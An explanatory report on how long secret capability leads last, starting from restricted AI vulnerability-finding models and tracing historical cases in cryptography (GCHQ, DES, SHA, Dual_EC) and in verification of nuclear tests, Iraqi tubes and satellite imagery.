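
### How long a head start can help

The number of known patches for open-source flaws grew by 532 between 22 May and 2 November, or roughly 100 a month. At that rate, fixing the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. This rough estimate overstates the problem, since many reports were recent and some concerned trivial flaws or duplicates. But it would have to be nine times too high for the repairs to fit into the five months that Mythos Preview's lead lasted.

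Keeping the model restricted for longer wouldn't have provided the missing time, because other people were getting comparable tools and finding the same flaws. VulnCheck reports that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in November, though a change in record-keeping could explain some of the jump. Anthropic has since cut its own period of secrecy from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. The same reasoning applies to restricted models, which become less valuable to defenders as others catch up.

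Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners had access to the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Two weeks was probably too short. Anthropic reported that maintainers took that long on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and users had to install the patch after that.

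New models will keep finding flaws that older ones missed. On 1 December, after two models solved the hardest hacking test Britain's AI Security Institute had built, the NCSC urged organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Advances like this can justify giving approved defenders a head start with each new capability, but not restricting an old capability after attackers have an equivalent, because the restriction then mainly affects defenders who lack approval. A government or company that wants to restrict a capability for longer would need evidence that attackers still can't get it elsewhere and that defenders are still using the time to fix flaws.

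## Secret government leads in cryptography

Mythos Preview's lead in building exploits lasted about five months. In cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, people working for or with intelligence agencies have kept discoveries from the public for much longer, in one case for about 16 years. These leads are better dated than those in any other field because the insiders dated their secret papers and later published some of them, and outsiders had meanwhile made the same discoveries independently.

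Until the 1970s, the US government had few outside competitors in cryptography. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), it kept the most advanced techniques classified, mainly for military, diplomatic and intelligence use. The market for commercial products was small.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key first. Delivering those keys was difficult for armed forces in the 1960s, but everyone assumed it was unavoidable. James Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* describes how Ellis, who worked for the communications-security branch of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, came to doubt that assumption. A wartime report from the Bell telephone company had proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear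 only noise, but the recipient could subtract it because they knew what it was. The callers needed no shared secret, because the recipient took part in hiding the message.

Ellis asked himself in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within minutes he proved that it could. His proof used three enormous look-up tables that anybody may read. The recipient picks a secret number *k*, finds the entry for *k* in the first table and announces it. The sender looks up that entry together with the message in the second table and sends back the result. The recipient looks up the result together with *k* in the third table and gets the message. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody without *k* can recover the message. Ellis wrote this up in January 1970, but the tables would have been too large to build, so somebody still had to find a formula that behaved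 like them.

Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and announces the product, *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N* and sends only the remainder after division by *N*. Anyone who knows the two primes can reverse this, but working them out from *N* is extremely hard. In January 1974 Malcolm Williamson proposed a scheme in which the sender and recipient take turns adding and removing their own encryption. He later thought of a simpler method, which lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line.

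Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford proposed the general idea publicly in June 1976, and in November they published the simpler method that Williamson had already found. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described the RSA algorithm in April 1977. Cocks's formula is a special case of RSA.

GCHQ kept its work on public key cryptography secret for another 20 years. It began publishing its papers in December 1997, and Diffie accepted its claim to parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that two of Ellis's 1970 papers were not released until 2016, when the agency's director gave a speech at MIT.

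The agencies seem to have made little use of their head start. In December 1977, Ellis wrote that GCHQ was now considering possible applications of public-key cryptography. Its American counterpart, the NSA, had also studied the method for years, but was unenthusiastic about it in a secret 1981 volume of lectures, discussed in *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide* (Bartl, 2015). The lecturer doubted that factoring large numbers would always be hard, and complained that keys would need about 1,000 bits and that one transmission error would make a whole message unreadable. He or she was not ready to accept the method as "a wave of the future". It is now the foundation of most everyday security on the internet, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The lecturer may have left out more secret uses, but this evidence suggests that the people who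 discovered the method second did more with it.

### The unexplained tables in DES

In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without protection, a thief could record the message authorising a payment and send it repeatedly. The US National Bureau of Standards (NBS) was then looking for a cipher for unclassified government data, and IBM submitted a later version of the cipher it had developed for the bank. After the NSA evaluated it, the NBS adopted it in 1977 as the *Data Encryption Standard* (DES).

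DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a key of 56 bits. It splits the 64 bits into two halves and then repeats these steps 16 times:

1. It stretches one half from 32 bits to 48 by using some bits twice, and combines the result with 48 bits of the key.
2. It cuts the result into eight groups of six bits. Each group goes to its own table, called an *S-box*, which replaces the six bits with four.
3. It shuffles the resulting 32 bits, combines them with the other half of the message, and swaps the halves.

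DES combines two bits with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Outside the S-boxes, DES only copies, moves and XORs bits. A cipher made only of these steps would reduce to simple equations, which an attacker could solve for the key. The security of DES therefore depends heavily on the numbers in the S-boxes.

The NBS published those numbers but not the reasons for choosing them. Because the NSA had advised IBM, some outsiders suspected a *trapdoor*, a hidden weakness that would let the agency read messages without the key. Hellman and six colleagues found patterns in the S-boxes in 1976 but could not know what the patterns were for. A deliberate pattern could have been either a defence or a trapdoor.

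The NBS held a workshop on the mathematics of DES on 21–22 September 1976, according to Branstad, Gait and Katzke. The participants judged the cipher sound but objected that IBM would not share all its design rules. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to discuss certain sensitive information.

### The short key and the Senate inquiry

Outsiders could judge for themselves the other suspected weakness, the key's length. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key, so cutting a key from 64 bits to 56 makes the search 256 times easier.

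At another NBS workshop, in August 1976, officials estimated that a search on their existing machines would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought that a special machine costing $10–12 million could do it in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The participants disagreed about the price and speed of future chips, not about secret mathematics.

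The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reported on an inquiry into these suspicions. The committee's staff had interviewed people from the NSA, the NBS, IBM and other organisations, and had analysed more than 200 pages of documents. The summary made three main findings about DES:

- The NSA had not tampered with the design, though it had "indirectly assisted" in developing the S-boxes.
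- It had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough.
- It had certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the cipher had no mathematical or statistical weakness.

The committee said it could not settle the scientific argument over how long a search for the key would take. It reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES adequate for at least five to ten years. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* notes that the full study remained secret and that many people were unconvinced. The summary was right that the S-boxes contained no known trapdoor, but readers had to trust the committee on this.

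The critics were right to worry about the key. By 1993, there was a published design for a $1 million machine that could find a DES key in 3.5 hours on average, according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a working DES-cracking machine in 1998.

### What IBM's designers knew

Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes in DES, explained them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He disclosed that IBM's team knew by 1974 of the attack now called differential cryptanalysis.

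The attack uses pairs of messages that differ in a known way. An attacker without the key doesn't know what goes into an S-box, because DES has already combined the message bits with key bits. But the difference between the two inputs doesn't depend on the key:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The attacker then looks for an input difference that often produces the same output difference. In the first S-box, the input difference 110100 produces the output difference 0010 for eight of the 32 possible input pairs. If all output differences were equally common, only two pairs would produce it. By linking likely differences from round to round, the attacker can predict how the final encrypted messages will differ. Pairs that match the prediction reveal bits of the key.

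IBM chose the S-boxes to make such predictions unreliable. Under one rule, no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs. Other rules made a difference spread to more S-boxes in neighbouring rounds, giving a prediction more chances to fail. The best available pattern holds for two rounds with a probability of 35/8,192, or about 1 in 234. An efficient attack has to predict 12 rounds correctly, so the overall probability is (35/8,192)^6, or about 1 in 2^47. The attack that Eli Biham and Shamir published against the full cipher therefore needs about 2^47 messages, which the attacker must choose and get encrypted on the victim's machine. The messages total more than a quadrillion bytes, which makes the attack impractical.

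IBM kept its design rules for DES secret after discussions with the NSA. Publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, an attack that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost part of its advantage over other countries. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining the method. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and several papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed.

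Coppersmith had an interest in defending DES, but by 1994 outsiders could test the published S-boxes against the published attack. They had no such attack in 1978, so although they could already see that the short key weakened DES, they took more than a decade to confirm that the secret design work had strengthened it.

Insiders still disagree about who did that work. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes Dickie George, an NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, as saying "We had to change the S-boxes". According to the Senate summary, IBM made all the decisions about the algorithm, and two of IBM's designers said that the NSA did not alter the design. George spent a year studying the old documents and found that the notes of different NSA teams sometimes conflicted.

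The NSA could not easily reassure the public, even when it had nothing to hide about DES. According to the 1981 lectures, the agency was not breaking the cipher and knew of no attack faster than trying every key. When asked whether the agency could break DES, the lecturer answered, "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." A "no" would have shown other countries the limit of the agency's skill, and a "yes" would have warned them that it was at least skilled enough to break DES.

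### The change to SHA

The NSA also designed the Secure Hash Algorithm, or SHA, which the NBS's successor, NIST, adopted as a standard in May 1993. A *hash function* reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint, which in SHA has 160 bits. People can sign the fingerprint instead of the whole message. Signing the fingerprint is unsafe if a forger can find a *collision*, two messages with the same fingerprint. Finding one by trial and error should take about 2^80 attempts.

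On 22 April 1994, NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a minor flaw in the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which they had designed, but did not explain it. NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) gave the correction that July. SHA expands each block of a message from 16 words to 80, making each new word by XORing four earlier ones. The corrected version, SHA-1, also rotates each new word by one bit. Schneier observed in *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994) that the rotation took one extra line of low-level code.

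Outsiders now knew where to look, as attackers do after a software patch, but they needed years to find an attack. Xiaoyun Wang found one in 1997, and Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published a similar one in 1998 in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*. In the original SHA, the expansion never mixes positions within a word, so an attacker can study each of the 32 positions separately, and each has only 65,536 possible starting patterns. Chabaud and Joux used this to find a method that needs about 2^61 attempts, roughly half a million times fewer than trial and error. The extra rotation defeats this method, and they called that strong evidence that the NSA's change had made SHA safer.

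The NSA's lead was still limited. It had released the weak version itself, apparently without knowing of the flaw. NIST's *Submissions Requested for Crypto Hash Workshop* reports that in February 2005 a team of outside researchers announced a way to break the corrected version, SHA-1. The NSA had either missed this weakness or kept quiet about it.

### A suspected back door in Dual_EC

The NSA used its secret knowledge to strengthen the public standards DES and SHA, but it probably used it to weaken Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for producing the random numbers from which computers make keys. An attacker who can predict those numbers can work out the keys.

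Dual_EC uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply a point by a number, but anyone who didn't choose the number can't practically recover it from the result. At each step, the generator uses its secret internal state to calculate a number *r*. It outputs all but 16 bits of the first coordinate of the point *rQ* and takes its next state from the point *rP*.

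Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two researchers at Microsoft, pointed out the danger at a conference in August 2007. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, suppose that somebody knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. That person sees an output, tries all 65,536 values of the missing bits and so obtains a short list of points that includes *rQ*. Multiplying the right one by *e* gives

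*e*(*rQ*) = *r*(*eQ*) = *rP*,

which reveals the generator's next state and therefore all its later output. Shumow and Ferguson tested this with a *Q* they had made themselves, and 32 bytes of output were enough every time. They expressly did not accuse NIST of planting a back door. They said only that nobody outside knew how the designers had chosen *Q*, or whether they had kept *e*.

Some people had noticed the attack earlier but had not publicised it, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* reports that someone who asked in 2004 where the points came from learned that the NSA had said not to discuss it. In early 2006, researchers found that the generator's numbers were slightly biased. NIST still published the standard that June, according to Niederhagen's *Dual EC*.

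The security company RSA made Dual_EC the default generator in its BSAFE software in 2004 and kept it as the default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. In 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had taken control of a standard to weaken it. RSA then told developers to stop using the default, as the cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). Techdirt writes that the NSA had given RSA $10 million to push the generator. In December 2013, slides from NIST confirmed that *P* and *Q* came from NSA designers, and NIST later withdrew Dual_EC.

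Nobody has published *e*, so the case against the NSA is strong but circumstantial. Before the leaks, Dual_EC looked much like DES, because both standards contained unexplained numbers that the NSA had influenced and didn't want people to discuss. That secrecy protected users of DES and probably harmed users of Dual_EC, so outsiders could not tell from the secrecy alone which kind of standard they had.

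Users of Dual_EC could have avoided trusting the NSA by generating a new random *Q* for each copy of the generator, as Shumow and Ferguson suggested. This would have made any stored *e* useless. The same precaution would probably have weakened DES, because people who replaced its S-boxes with random ones would have removed a defence they didn't know about.

### How long the leads lasted

The table measures each lead from the earliest dated evidence of secret knowledge to the first public account.

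| Discovery | Known in secret | Known publicly | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA-type encryption | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key agreement over an open line | Williamson, written up on 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months on paper |
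| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, then Biham and Shamir, from 1990 | About 16 years |
| Flaw in the original SHA | NSA, by 22 April 1994 | Chabaud and Joux, 1998 | About 4 years |

Ellis writes that Williamson had the idea well before writing it up, so Williamson's lead was longer than three months. Dual_EC does not fit in the table because the NSA's probable advantage was a secret number, which outsiders could not rediscover through ingenuity.

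### What ended them

Academic research ended every lead in the table, and DES greatly encouraged that research. George said that DES gave outside mathematicians a problem to work on, after which the NSA no longer had a monopoly. Schneier made a similar point in 1994, calling the public release of DES the agency's biggest cryptography mistake. George also said that the NSA had benefited greatly from seeing outsiders try to break DES.

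The government funded some of the public research that competed with the NSA's. When the NSA approached the National Science Foundation in 1977, the foundation agreed to show the agency research proposals on cryptography but kept the right to fund them regardless, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The NSA then drafted a law that would have let a board restrict sensitive publications for up to five years, with prison for offenders. The proposal made no progress in Congress. A voluntary review of papers followed, but the reviewers asked for very few changes.

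Commercial demand helped less directly. Banks and computer companies needed encryption, and once they had a public standard, researchers had a reason to attack it. By March 1994, one study had counted 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries. But demand did not by itself reveal any secret method. IBM served these customers while keeping differential cryptanalysis to itself.

Leaks mattered most for Dual_EC. Outsiders correctly warned of the possible back door in public in 2007, but the companies and officials in charge did not act on the warning, and the standard stayed in use until the disclosures of 2013 made the danger hard to ignore.

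### Leads that remain secret

These cases don't give a reliable average, because nobody can count leads that are still secret. An observer in 1990 could not have filled in any row of the table, because GCHQ had not yet disclosed its work, Coppersmith had not explained the S-boxes, and SHA did not exist. If an agency made a discovery in 1974 that outsiders still haven't matched, its lead is now more than 50 years long but isn't on any list. Known leads are therefore probably shorter than leads in general.

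Ellis explained that agencies normally reveal such secrets only once they can gain nothing more from keeping them. They may also prefer to reveal successes. The National Security Archive (2008), a private research group that collects declassified documents, had to request the NSA's internal history of the Cold War, and found the volume on the 1970s heavily censored. The group says the CIA has consistently refused to release its histories of less successful episodes. Researchers may therefore miss both the agencies' longest leads and many cases in which outsiders were ahead.

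Some evidence has still emerged that the secret lead was uneven. By 1994 Mitsuru Matsui had developed *linear cryptanalysis*, which looks for S-box outputs that a simple sum of input bits predicts better than chance. Against DES it needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker doesn't have to choose that text. Coppersmith identified a design rule that would have given better protection, but as far as he remembered, IBM had not used it. So IBM's team had probably not foreseen the attack, though the NSA could have known of it and said nothing. GCHQ also failed to anticipate a family of public-key methods that Ralph Merkle and Hellman introduced in 1977, but this mattered little because the methods proved weak.

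### From secret methods to private models

Anyone who understands a cryptographic method can use it. Diffie and Hellman needed no secret equipment to repeat what GCHQ had done. An outsider who learns how a leading AI model works, however, still needs its weights, or enough chips and data to train another one. A general-purpose model can also give its holder leads in many fields at once, including cryptography. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic discoveries made by unreleased models.

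The NSA's leads closed because, as the 1981 lecturer conceded, it had "no monopoly on brains". If discoveries come to depend more on the model than on the researcher, people without the strongest models may lose their best means of catching up, and leads could last longer than those in the table. But if public models stay only a few months behind the strongest ones, people could use them to make the same discoveries soon afterwards, and a 16-year lead would be very hard to keep.

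## Satellites, nuclear tests and claims the public could not check

Outsiders caught up with the NSA because anyone able enough could rediscover a cipher or an attack on one. But working out how large an explosion in Kazakhstan was, or what an Iraqi factory was making, requires observation, and governments usually have better satellites, sensors and informants than their critics. The critics have still won some of the arguments, mostly when an event left evidence that the government did not control.

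### The charge that the Soviet Union was cheating

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, but both countries said they were observing it from 1976. The American government relied on seismology, the study of waves that travel through the Earth, to check Soviet compliance.

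An underground explosion sends out *P waves*, compressions that pass through rock much as sound passes through air. Seismologists measure these waves at many stations, average the results into a magnitude, and convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. The US government kept its own formula secret, but it had published the yields of enough American tests for others to derive one. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this version for large explosions in Nevada, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *m* is the magnitude:

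log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95.

For a Soviet test, a seismologist must first subtract a correction from *m*, because the two countries' test sites lie on different rock. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs less, so an explosion there looks larger from a distance than an equal explosion in Nevada. American officials had seen the effect by 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton test on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons (van der Vink and Paine, *The Politics of Verification*, 1993).

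Whether the Soviet Union seemed to be cheating depended on the size of this correction. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. With no correction, the formula gives about 630 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, which the US government adopted in 1977, it gives 355 kilotons, still more than twice the limit. With a correction of 0.45, which Evernden and Marsh favoured for Semipalatinsk, it gives 173 kilotons, and most of the apparent violation disappears.

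According to van der Vink and Paine, the scientific panel that advised the Air Force agreed unanimously that a correction was necessary, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. This caution is sensible for a military planner, but it makes lawful tests near the limit look like violations. From 1981 until 1990, the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

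*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes the correction as the Carter administration's way of avoiding a confrontation with Moscow. It also argues that analysts could compare tests at the same Soviet site with great accuracy, and that the pattern strongly suggested cheating. But such a comparison only ranks the tests by size, so it can't show that the largest exceeded 150 kilotons unless analysts know the yield of at least one of them.

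### A second kind of wave

Critics of the charge could test the correction without secret data, because explosions also make *Rayleigh waves*, which travel along the surface. The hot rock deep under Nevada hardly affects long Rayleigh waves, so the same formula works at both countries' sites. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University used these waves to calibrate the P-wave estimates in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984), and confirmed that the difference between the sites was large. The University of Alaska Geophysical Institute contrasts their result, close to 150 kilotons, with claims of 260 to 800.

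Evernden and Marsh used the two researchers' measurements of 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, the P-wave estimates were three to four times as large as the Rayleigh-wave estimates. The estimates still differed widely with a correction of 0.2, but they agreed for Semipalatinsk with a correction of 0.45. The Soviet Union had also for decades published P-wave arrival times at a Semipalatinsk station. P waves travel more slowly through rock that weakens them, so the arrival times gave another estimate of the correction, which was also 0.45.

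These methods couldn't clear the Soviet Union completely. Even with the larger correction, Evernden and Marsh put the five biggest explosions at 155 to 195 kilotons. They thought the tests might have slightly exceeded the limit, the correction might still be too small, or local rock might have distorted the result. Outsiders could refute a charge of testing at double the limit, but they could not have settled a dispute about 15 kilotons.

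The critics also had ties to the government. Evernden worked for the US Geological Survey and Marsh for a national laboratory. Some of the first studies to show the effect came from inside the Defense Department, which cleared them for publication in the early 1970s. If it had not, the public argument would have started much later.

### How officials described uncertainty

The Reagan administration told Congress that its seismic estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But if a country cheated by testing at 300 kilotons, the test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less. If the errors were random, two such tests had less than one chance in 1,600 of both measuring that low. Van der Vink and Paine therefore argue that a country could not safely cheat within the range of uncertainty.

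The factor of two also described only one method. Random errors partly cancel when seismologists combine independent measurements, which gives

*F* = *K*^(1/√*Z*),

where *K* is the uncertainty factor of each method and *Z* is the number of methods. Two methods with a factor of 2 have a combined factor of 1.6, and three have 1.5. A mistaken site correction doesn't cancel in this way, because it shifts every P-wave estimate in the same direction. To remove it, somebody had to set off or identify an explosion of known size near the Soviet site.

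### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed at a workshop in Moscow that American and Soviet scientists monitor each other's nuclear test sites. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, obtained his government's approval over a weekend. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk site, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* by von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), who all took part in the scientific exchanges they describe.

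The stations had no nuclear tests to record at first, because Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing in August 1985 and did not resume it until February 1987. But the scientists could study the local rock. The American team leader, Jonathan Berger, said it was of a different type from the rock in the western United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*. The scientists later set off chemical explosions nearby to measure how well the rock carried seismic waves. Physics Today reported that after the September 1987 explosions, the Soviet side expressed interest in five more stations, more than 1,000 kilometres away.

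The stations had a political effect before they could be scientifically useful. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues credit the vote to the display of Soviet openness. The Senate took another six years to agree to a halt.

The US government complained about missing data but turned down chances to collect it. In 1987, a Pentagon official told the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" from Soviet ground. Later that year, the White House rejected a proposal by members of Congress for 12 official seismic stations inside the Soviet Union. Van der Vink and Paine attributed this to a conflict of interest, since the agencies judging whether the country could verify a test ban opposed a ban. Van der Vink and Paine also had a stake in the dispute, because Paine worked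 for the NRDC and van der Vink for a university consortium that was installing seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

### The 1988 experiment

President Reagan wanted a different instrument, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. They estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 and called it a direct measurement, but the result depends heavily on the rock and the geometry. For a test near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also can't detect a secret test, because the tester has to let the inspectors in beforehand.

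In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans use CORRTEX on an American test. CORRTEX reportedly measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit. American officials replied that the test was clearly below the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS agreed, reporting that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured the planned yield of 140 kilotons. A reading of 163 is compatible with a true yield of 140, since every instrument has some error. The United States had been less willing to accept that explanation for Soviet tests.

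The Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests and agreed to their publication, but the US government refused to publish them. A Soviet journal then printed the yields of many other tests in 1989. A seismic array in Norway had recorded four of the more recent tests, and its measurements matched the published yields to within 30%, the accuracy that the administration had claimed for CORRTEX.

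In February 1990, the Bush administration's first report on Soviet compliance dropped the charge of "likely" violation and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The critics were right, and they had published most of their case by 1984, about six years before the wording changed.

### Aluminium tubes in Iraq

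Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American officials said Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes for gas centrifuges, spinning machines that enrich uranium. The CIA inferred from the number of tubes that Iraq planned to run tens of thousands of centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). But nuclear experts at the Energy Department's laboratories and at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) thought the tubes were more likely parts for short-range rockets, which Iraq had declared. They criticised the CIA's assertion that the tubes were unsuitable for that use.

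The government therefore had both the right answer and the wrong one. The intelligence agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 cited Iraq's willingness to pay premium prices as a sign that it valued the tubes highly. According to Brookings, the Energy Department checked this by asking an American manufacturer for a quotation on the same tubes, and the price was higher than the one Iraq had negotiated. Anyone with the specifications could have made the same inquiry without a spy satellite. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency backed the claim about prices anyway, and Brookings found that the Energy Department's analysts were effectively shut out of the process.

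The public heard much less about the doubts than about the centrifuges. Officials played down dissent from the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The bureau had also doubted reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, but some later documents, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration, omitted its objection.

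Outside experts could judge whether tubes of the reported kind suited a centrifuge, and they could read United Nations inspectors' reports from Iraq. But they could not examine the intelligence on the purchases or find out how many government specialists disagreed with the official view. An attempt to buy metal tubes produces no signal like the P waves from an underground nuclear test, so critics had no independent measurement to compare with the CIA's claims.

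The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in a July 2004 report that the information available to the agencies had pointed to conventional rockets. PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) quotes the committee's broader verdict that the main conclusions of the 2002 estimate were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. The Carnegie Endowment's *Statement on Intelligence Report* (2004) said the failure had been evident from open sources "for many months". By then occupying forces had been searching Iraq for over a year without finding the weapons, so the statement doesn't show that people relying on open sources could have been confident before the war.

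International inspectors had the best outside evidence because they could visit Iraqi sites. The IAEA's view of the tubes held up well, but it did not stop the invasion. Access to a site helps inspectors find out what is there, though a government that has already made up its mind can disregard their findings.

### Sharper commercial satellites

Satellite photographs let outsiders look for themselves, within limits on *resolution*. Resolution is usually given as the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 50 centimetres, a car is a small block of pixels. Halving that width quadruples the number of pixels in the same area.

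American companies need a government licence to sell satellite images of the Earth, and the licences long limited those images to a resolution of 50 centimetres even when the satellites could take sharper ones. In June 2014 the Commerce Department allowed DigitalGlobe to sell images at 25 centimetres, as Spatial Source's *US relaxes limit on satellite resolution* (2014) reported. The timing suited the company, which, according to the image seller Apollo Mapping, was about to launch a satellite with a resolution of 31 centimetres.

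Rules introduced in 2020 made restrictions on satellites depend on what competitors offer. NOAA, which issues the licences, puts a satellite in Tier 1 if suppliers outside the American licensing system already offer substantially the same data (*Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023*, 2023). Tier 3 is for satellites that nobody else can match, and its licences carried extra temporary conditions. The Defense Department insisted that these include a limit on the resolution of radar images, which a satellite can take at night and through cloud.

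On 19 July 2023 the first set of these conditions expired, and NOAA removed 39 of them. Breaking Defense reported that companies could then use certain imaging modes over more than 99% of the Earth's surface. According to Defense Daily, the radar company Umbra responded by releasing an image at 16-centimetre resolution, which it called the sharpest any commercial satellite had produced. Umbra had the image ready when the cap ended, which suggests that the rule, more than the technology, had limited what the public could see.

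The tier system includes a published reason for ending a restriction, which the AI access rules of 2026 lacked. An equivalent rule for AI would allow general sale of a model's hacking skills once an open-weight model offered substantially the same ones. The rule would work less well for AI, because two models' abilities are harder to compare than two satellites' pixels, and because a dangerous skill remains dangerous when foreign competitors also offer it.

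### What one photograph gave away

On 30 August 2019, President Trump tweeted a detailed picture of a damaged launch pad at Semnan in Iran, where a rocket had exploded the day before. He added that the United States had not been involved. Within hours, amateurs and journalists were working out where the picture came from.

Christiaan Triebert of The New York Times used the shadows to estimate that the photo was taken between 1:30 and 2:30 in the afternoon. Hobbyists track secret satellites with ordinary telescopes and publish their orbits. According to Spaceflight Now's *Surveillance photos reveal apparent explosion on Iranian launch pad*, Michael Thompson, a graduate student, used this orbital data to show that the American spy satellite USA-224 had passed over Semnan shortly after 2:10. The astronomer Cees Bassa calculated the camera's viewing direction from features of the pad, and David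 reports that the direction also matched USA-224. Marco Langbroek, another satellite watcher, simulated the view from the satellite's position at 14:14 local time and got what he called "a very good match".

The picture also gave away how well the satellite could see. Futurism cites an estimate of 10 centimetres per pixel. EA WorldView describes an analysis that put the satellite at a height of 382 kilometres and compared its 2.4-metre optics with the Hubble telescope's. These figures fit together. The smallest detail a telescope can separate is about 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror width, which for green light comes to

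1.22 × 0.00000055 m × 382,000 m ÷ 2.4 m ≈ 0.11 m.

At 10 centimetres per pixel, the spy satellite recorded nearly ten times as many pixels for each patch of ground as a commercial satellite at 31 centimetres. But the public already knew about the explosion from NPR, which had reported it on 29 August with commercial pictures of smoke rising from the pad, according to MPR News' *President Trump tweets sensitive surveillance image of Iran* (2019). Iran later blamed a technical fault. The commercial pictures showed that something had blown up, but neither they nor the secret picture could show why, so nobody could use them to test the president's denial of American involvement.

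### Images withheld in 2026

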